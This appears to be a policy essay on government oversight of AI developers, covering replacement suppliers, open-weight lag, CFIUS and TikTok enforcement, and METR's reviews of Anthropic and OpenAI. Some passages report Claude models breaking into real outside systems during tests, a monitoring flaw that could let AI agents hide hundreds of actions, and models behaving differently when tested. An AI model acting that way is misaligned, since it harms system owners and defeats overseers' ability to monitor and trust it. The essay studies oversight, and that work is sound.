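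The programme therefore met its main goal. GAO found that USEC had consistently paid Russia and accepted its deliveries on time, and Timbie argues that the company's interest in controlling the flow of Russian fuel came to match the government's interest in keeping it moving. But he also describes a constant struggle in which both governments had to intervene repeatedly. A state-owned agent might have needed fewer interventions, though USEC's behaviour in 1996 makes this uncertain. The United States also lost most of its own enrichment capacity, which the law privatising USEC was meant to protect.

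The government's right to replace USEC constrained the company more than the reporting duties or the promise about plants did. It worked in 1999 because other companies were willing to take over and because USEC valued its exclusive access to Russian fuel, which came to supply about half of its sales. A government that wants to discipline an AI developer likewise needs an alternative supplier and the ability to withdraw something the developer values highly.

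### Replacing Anthropic at the Pentagon

*Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. It later added Oracle, bringing the total to eight.

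The Pentagon also cut the time it takes to clear new suppliers from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. A new supplier could therefore be cleared before the six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from the company and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, relying on one model had been a mistake because any developer might fall behind.

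It is harder to tell what the Pentagon lost by switching. Michael told reporters that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up. Neither account is conclusive, because Michael had a strong interest in presenting the move as a success and people often dislike losing a familiar tool.

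Competition strengthened the Pentagon as a customer but made Anthropic's two restrictions much less useful to the people they were meant to protect. A company that refuses to supply AI for mass surveillance cannot prevent the surveillance if another company will supply the AI. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that several of the replacement suppliers have also said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon describes the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use", and a company's public statement does not bind its customer unless the contract contains the same limit.

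The government remained interested in Anthropic even with eight suppliers. The White House reopened talks with Anthropic in April, after the company unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Michael said in May that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was a "separate national security moment". Having several suppliers keeps a government from depending on one developer for an ordinary product, but the government may still want a capability that only one developer has.

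### How long a delay can keep a capability back

A delay can keep a capability out of general use only until open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with the best closed models.

Estimates from 2026 of how far open models lag vary with the tests used. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months on its combined index of model abilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses another index and finds that the best open-weight model lagged by 3.4 months in mid-2026, compared with almost ten months at the end of 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

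The private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, because a developer can train its model on published questions, deliberately or by accident. But a cautious regulator should plan for the shorter estimate of 3.4 months, or about 103 days. The longest delay under Larkspur's special share, 20 working days, falls well within that period, and a single 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act also fits. A year-long refusal would outlast all these estimates, and by then attackers could probably download a similar model.

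These figures are averages over many abilities, and open-weight models may be closer in some dangerous fields and further behind in others. If open-weight developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, delaying a closed model's release may also slow them down by depriving them of training material. A delay could then remain useful for somewhat longer than the figures suggest.

### Equal rules for every developer

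In the example of Larkspur and Teasel, the simplest remedy was to delay both. The bills before Congress likewise set duties for every developer above a threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stricter system for any model trained with more than about 10^26 operations. Companies would first tell the government about a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval to train or release the model. The government would let only compliant companies gather the advanced chips they need.

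Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies are involved. He expects regulators to deal with five to ten developers, and notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But he assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing, and accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if it did not. Open-weight developers that stay within months of the frontier with less computing make that assumption less certain. Equal national rules are still worthwhile, because they remove the advantage that careless domestic competitors would have, and a developer's closest competitors are usually domestic.

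### Agreements between states

To reach foreign developers, Belfield proposes an international agency that would check whether each country's rules were good enough. A second agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that failed the check. Access to chips gives governments a reason to join, but countries that can make their own have less reason. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required reports on large training runs. President Trump revoked it four months later, so an agreement would also have to survive changes of government.

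The uranium programme is an encouraging precedent, because former enemies let each other inspect sensitive plants. American experts visited four Russian sites and fitted instruments to the pipes in which Russia diluted the uranium, and Russian experts visited the American plants that received the fuel. The instruments could measure directly whether weapons material was disappearing. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, although they could count chips and look for unreported training runs. Russia also badly needed the money from the deal. A country would be much less willing to accept an agreement that only required it to slow its developers down.

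### A single public-private project

A more radical remedy is to merge the competitors. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with private companies. It would start as a pilot, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Developers inside it would have no reason to rush a model out before their partners, and the project could keep its model weights at a few heavily guarded sites.

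*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes full public ownership instead of a partnership. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. A public laboratory would not need to seek profits, unlike the public fund that Schneier and Sanders had opposed. But the proposal depends on private investors abandoning the companies. Schneier and Sanders believe the companies cannot last as private firms, but accept that the timing is uncertain.

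The main objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. Whoever directed it would control the most capable models, with no independent developer of similar strength to refuse an improper order or reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers. One project would also be a single target for thieves, and a mistake in its safety methods would affect every model it made.

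Supporters can answer that several governments would share control, so no president could misuse the project alone. This safeguard would be weaker in practice if most of the chips and data centres were in one country. The host could cut off its partners without warning, as the American government's order to Anthropic did to users in allied countries in June 2026.

A merger would also prevent a government from threatening to replace a developer, since no other organisation could do the work. That threat worked against USEC, and having other suppliers let the Pentagon replace Anthropic. Governments would do better to start with equal rules and delays shorter than the open-weight lag, and to merge only tasks in which competition helps nobody, such as testing whether models can help with biological weapons. At least two developers should remain independent of each other, so that a government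 can refuse one and still have a supplier.

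## Monitoring, enforcement and tests of whether the rights work

A government with a second supplier is in a position to refuse a developer, but it must first learn what the developer plans to do, and the developer nearly always knows this before the government does.

| Event | What the government needs to know | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Planned sale | The buyer, the terms and who will control the votes | When the sale closes, often months after signing |
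| Training run | Its size, its location and the safeguards around it | When staff start testing or using a model nobody has contained properly |
| Test results | Every result, including failed and abandoned tests | On release, or earlier if the company uses the model itself |
| Security breach | Who got in and whether they copied any weights | Within hours, because nobody can recall a copy |
| Departure of key staff | Who is leaving, why, and who will replace them | When the team has started work elsewhere |

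The notice period must also give the government enough time to review a release. Larkspur, the invented developer, gives 20 working days' notice of a release, and the Secretary of Commerce must answer within ten. If evaluators need eight days to test the model and lawyers then need four to write down the reasons for a refusal, the Secretary has to use the one extension the charter allows.

### Where the information comes from

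The company's own reports are the state's cheapest source of information. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a company can report only what it has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the mistake and a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

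Anthropic was candid about this, and it found the fourth case only because outsiders had asked for files. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier.

Audits check a company's records against a standard. They work well for duties that produce regular records, such as keeping a list of the people who can copy model weights, but they are poor at finding rare events. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had appeared in only one transcript, an auditor who randomly sampled one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

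An auditor also needs a claim that can be true or false. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI safety is premature for this reason. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk, she writes, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A licence condition that "risk must be low" would therefore give an auditor little to check, but an auditor can check whether a developer ran a named test, handed over the raw results and waited for an answer.

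Staff on site hear of problems early, but they may have too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's industry sells security assessments, but the comparison with banking supports his point, since banks have whole teams of resident examiners and far more settled rules.

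Employees know what managers have left out of a report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its protection covers employees who work on assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who sees something alarming must rely on more general laws. Many people also wait until they have left to speak out. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and then said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Former employees no longer see what the company does. A regulator should therefore have a confidential channel for current staff, including contractors, and be able to protect their jobs and shares while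 it investigates.

### TikTok's draft agreement

The American government once considered an agreement that combined most of these methods. TikTok, a video platform with about 170 million monthly users in the United States, belonged to ByteDance, which has large operations in China. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell whatever supported TikTok's American service. ByteDance went to court, and in 2021 the two sides put the case on hold to negotiate a national security agreement. TikTok submitted its last draft in August 2022. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) sets out the main terms:

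- A separate American unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would guard users' data and run the platform's sensitive functions. The government would approve the people in charge of it.
- The software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, including the engine that chooses which videos people see. It would finish its first inspection within 180 days.
- ByteDance could see protected data, such as passwords and personal details, only under strict procedures. It would still receive public posts and some other data, including encrypted phone numbers.
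- The government could suspend the service if TikTok used code that Oracle had not inspected or broke the rules on protected data.

OpenAI's agreement with California contains nothing as strong as the last of these. The US government nevertheless rejected the draft agreement with ByteDance, partly because it did not think it could tell whether the company was complying. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would have kept writing the code. Officials said there were about 2 billion lines of it and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. Even if Oracle could check every line, they said, China could use the platform's commercial features to exert influence that a code review would not reveal. They also expected the American unit's staff to give in to pressure from ByteDance.

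The power to suspend the service had the same weakness, because the draft let the government use it only after certain breaches, which the government doubted it would detect. Officials wanted to be able to act on their own assessment of the danger.

TikTok replied that Oracle could speed up its inspection with standard industry methods, and that anonymising data would protect users. It said no other CFIUS mitigation agreement had included a remedy of the same magnitude as the suspension power. It had also voluntarily adopted some of the proposed safeguards. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but cited censorship by ByteDance and TikTok in other countries.

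In December 2024 the court treated these as disagreements of judgment, not fact, and deferred to the government. It upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The judges did not test whether Oracle could have done the job, so their opinion is good evidence of why officials distrusted the agreement but weak evidence that it would have failed. They also warned that a power to suspend the platform would involve officials in its daily running and raise free speech questions. The same objection would apply to a minister's power to switch off a chatbot.

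An American-owned AI developer would give the government less reason to suspect bad faith, but inspecting its code would be even less useful. Much of a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that no inspector can read like a program, so evaluators have to test the model itself. But a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### The joint venture of 2026

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump postponed enforcement for a year while his administration arranged a deal. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American platform on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would treat the joint venture as under foreign control. Other investors, including existing ByteDance shareholders, own the rest.

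Americans hold most of the seven seats on the venture's board. The venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, moderating content and retraining the recommendation engine on American data, while ByteDance's side keeps advertising and online shopping. Oracle stores the data and checks that the venture follows its security terms.

The change of ownership removed much of the need to trust ByteDance, which monitoring alone could not do. But Oracle now owns part of the company it inspects, so it would lose money if it reported a serious fault.

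### How CFIUS watches its agreements

Once CFIUS accepts a national security agreement, the departments most concerned, often Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, monitor it. They read the company's regular reports, approve its security officers, appoint outside auditors and visit its sites. At the end of 2023 CFIUS was monitoring 246 agreements and sets of conditions, and officials had made 43 site visits that year. If they spread the visits evenly, each would get one about every six years. Officials can concentrate on the riskiest cases, but most companies have little reason to expect a visit in any given year.

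In August 2024, CFIUS announced its largest penalty, a $60 million fine for the mobile operator T-Mobile. T-Mobile, which has a German parent, had signed an agreement in 2018 when it planned to merge with a competitor, Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS concluded that this had harmed national security. T-Mobile blamed technical problems in combining the two companies' systems. It said the data came from a small number of law enforcement requests and had never left the law enforcement community.

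The late reports weakened the agreement as much as the leaks did, because they delayed the government's investigation. The penalty came three years after the last breach and equalled about seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. Since December 2024, CFIUS has been able to fine a company up to $5 million for each breach of an agreement, or a sum based on the value of the deal or the owner's stake, whichever is higher. The law therefore allows fines that a large company would notice, but CFIUS has yet to show that it will impose them.

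A smaller case from the same year is more relevant to an AI developer's board. CFIUS fined a company $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors. The removal left the post of security director vacant and the government security committee unable to function. The agreement was still in force, but nobody inside the company was carrying it out. A government that relies on an approved director should require the company to report a vacancy at once and to suspend the decisions that director supervises until a successor arrives.

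### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Evaluators face a similar difficulty when a company chooses what they see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that in July its models had posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal version of its report.

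Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's training methods or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

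The researchers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and whether the public version gave a fair picture. They could not discover what Anthropic itself had overlooked, such as the transcripts missing from its July search. An earlier METR team had more information. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's first such report, it followed up the company's arguments and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation.

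Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the October review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Another METR team spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

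The longer access did lead METR to disagree with Anthropic on a point that would matter to a government. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a licence had tied extra duties to that threshold, Anthropic alone would have decided whether those duties applied.

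OpenAI allowed a shorter visit in July and August, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, sent one researcher each. They found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but that the researchers had not verified this. The public summary left out material that OpenAI had redacted. A government that relied on such a review would know about the flaws but would have to trust OpenAI that they had been fixed.

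Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have offices, company laptops and access to internal systems broadly like that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six may publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic may redact only a limited range of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

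Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access still depends on company policy. One co-author of the study of Anthropic's research received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR's updated rules would require that person to withdraw. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but takes no money from them, which makes it more independent than a paid auditor.

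A statute could fill the main gaps. It could give evaluators a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, let them return to check repairs, and let them send the regulator an unredacted report even when the public receives a shorter one. The regulator could keep commercial secrets confidential, so Anthropic's reason for its redactions would not apply to the regulator's copy.

### From a warning to a court order

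A government that finds a breach needs a response that fits it. American law gives CFIUS several options. It can agree a plan with the company to fix the breach, impose a fine, require the company to report its foreign deals for the next five years, or ask a court for an order. It can also reopen a deal it has already approved, but only if the breach was intentional and serious and no other remedy can address it.

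A similar sequence for Larkspur might be:

1. Question. The regulator asks what happened. Larkspur must answer within two working days and keep all the records.
2. Warning. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the regulator names the breach in writing and sets a date for correcting it.
3. Plan. Larkspur agrees a series of repairs with deadlines, and an evaluator whom the regulator chooses checks each one.
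4. Fine. If Larkspur misses a deadline or hid the breach, it pays a penalty that grows every day and is large enough to exceed what it gained.
5. Limited suspension. The regulator stops the activity that caused the danger, such as one release or one series of tests, and leaves other services running.
6. Court order. A judge orders Larkspur to comply. Managers who disobey can be fined or jailed for contempt.

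The regulator should start at step 5 if weights are about to leave the company or a model is already causing harm. It should then go to court within days to justify the suspension. In other cases, the early steps also protect the developer, because a minister who is angry about something else has to identify an actual breach. Defense Secretary Hegseth skipped all such steps in his dispute with Anthropic.

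A threat is not credible when carrying it out would hurt the government or the public more than the breach does. Suppose that shutting down all of Larkspur's services would cost the company 1,000. The shutdown would also cut off hospitals and ministries, so Larkspur thinks there is only a 1% chance that the government would order one over a late report. The expected cost to Larkspur is therefore 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A fine of 50 that it considers 60% likely has an expected cost of 0.6 × 50 = 30, so the fine deters it three times as much.

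This is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let USEC keep its certificate in 2000. In the more complicated case of TikTok, the ban was due to begin on 19 January 2025, and the app went offline for about half a day. The president then repeatedly postponed enforcement because he did not want to take the platform away from 170 million people. ByteDance eventually gave up most of the American business, so even a doubtful threat can have some effect if the government leaves it in place long enough. But a developer that released dangerous models during a year-long delay like this would have done its harm before the deal was signed.

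### A checklist for a parliament or an auditor

An auditor testing whether a right works should begin with the company's own log of decisions, because the government's file contains only the decisions it heard about. Suppose Larkspur made 20 decisions in a year that needed consent, told the Secretary about 15 of them, and received an answer on time for 12. The Secretary's file would show that officials answered 80% of requests on time, but only 60% of the decisions that needed consent received a timely answer.

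For each decision, the auditor can ask five questions.

| Question | Where to look | Sign that the company is evading the right | Sign that the state is failing or misusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did notice arrive before the decision? | Board minutes, contracts and release logs, with their dates | Staff had begun to carry out the plan before the company gave notice | Officials left the notice unread or passed its contents to a competitor |
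| Did the state have staff able to judge it? | Evaluators' qualifications, clearances, hours worked and own test results | The company sent a summary and withheld the raw results | Officials copied the company's conclusions, or the person deciding had ties to a competitor |
| Did the state answer on time? | The dates of each request, extension and answer | The company sent incomplete files and blamed the regulator for the delay | Officials used silence as a veto, or extended the deadline without a stated need |
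| Did the company change course? | The plan in the notice, compared with what an evaluator later found | The company renamed the project or moved it to a subsidiary and went ahead | The change helped a minister politically and did nothing about the danger |
| Were reasons recorded? | The written decision and notes of calls and meetings | Nobody at the company can say who approved the decision | Officials wrote the reasons afterwards, or treated two similar developers differently without explaining why |

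The Granite City intervention does worst on the last question, because the government published no decision. Belgium's gas shares, which required formal reasons, would pass that test.

A year without refusals is hard to interpret. The company may have dropped its worst plans because it expected a refusal, or the government may have missed them. To find out which, the auditor can interview engineers in confidence about plans that managers abandoned, and check whether evaluators found any problems before the company reported them. If evaluators have found no such problems in several years, the auditor should give a second team the same access for a month and see whether it finds any.
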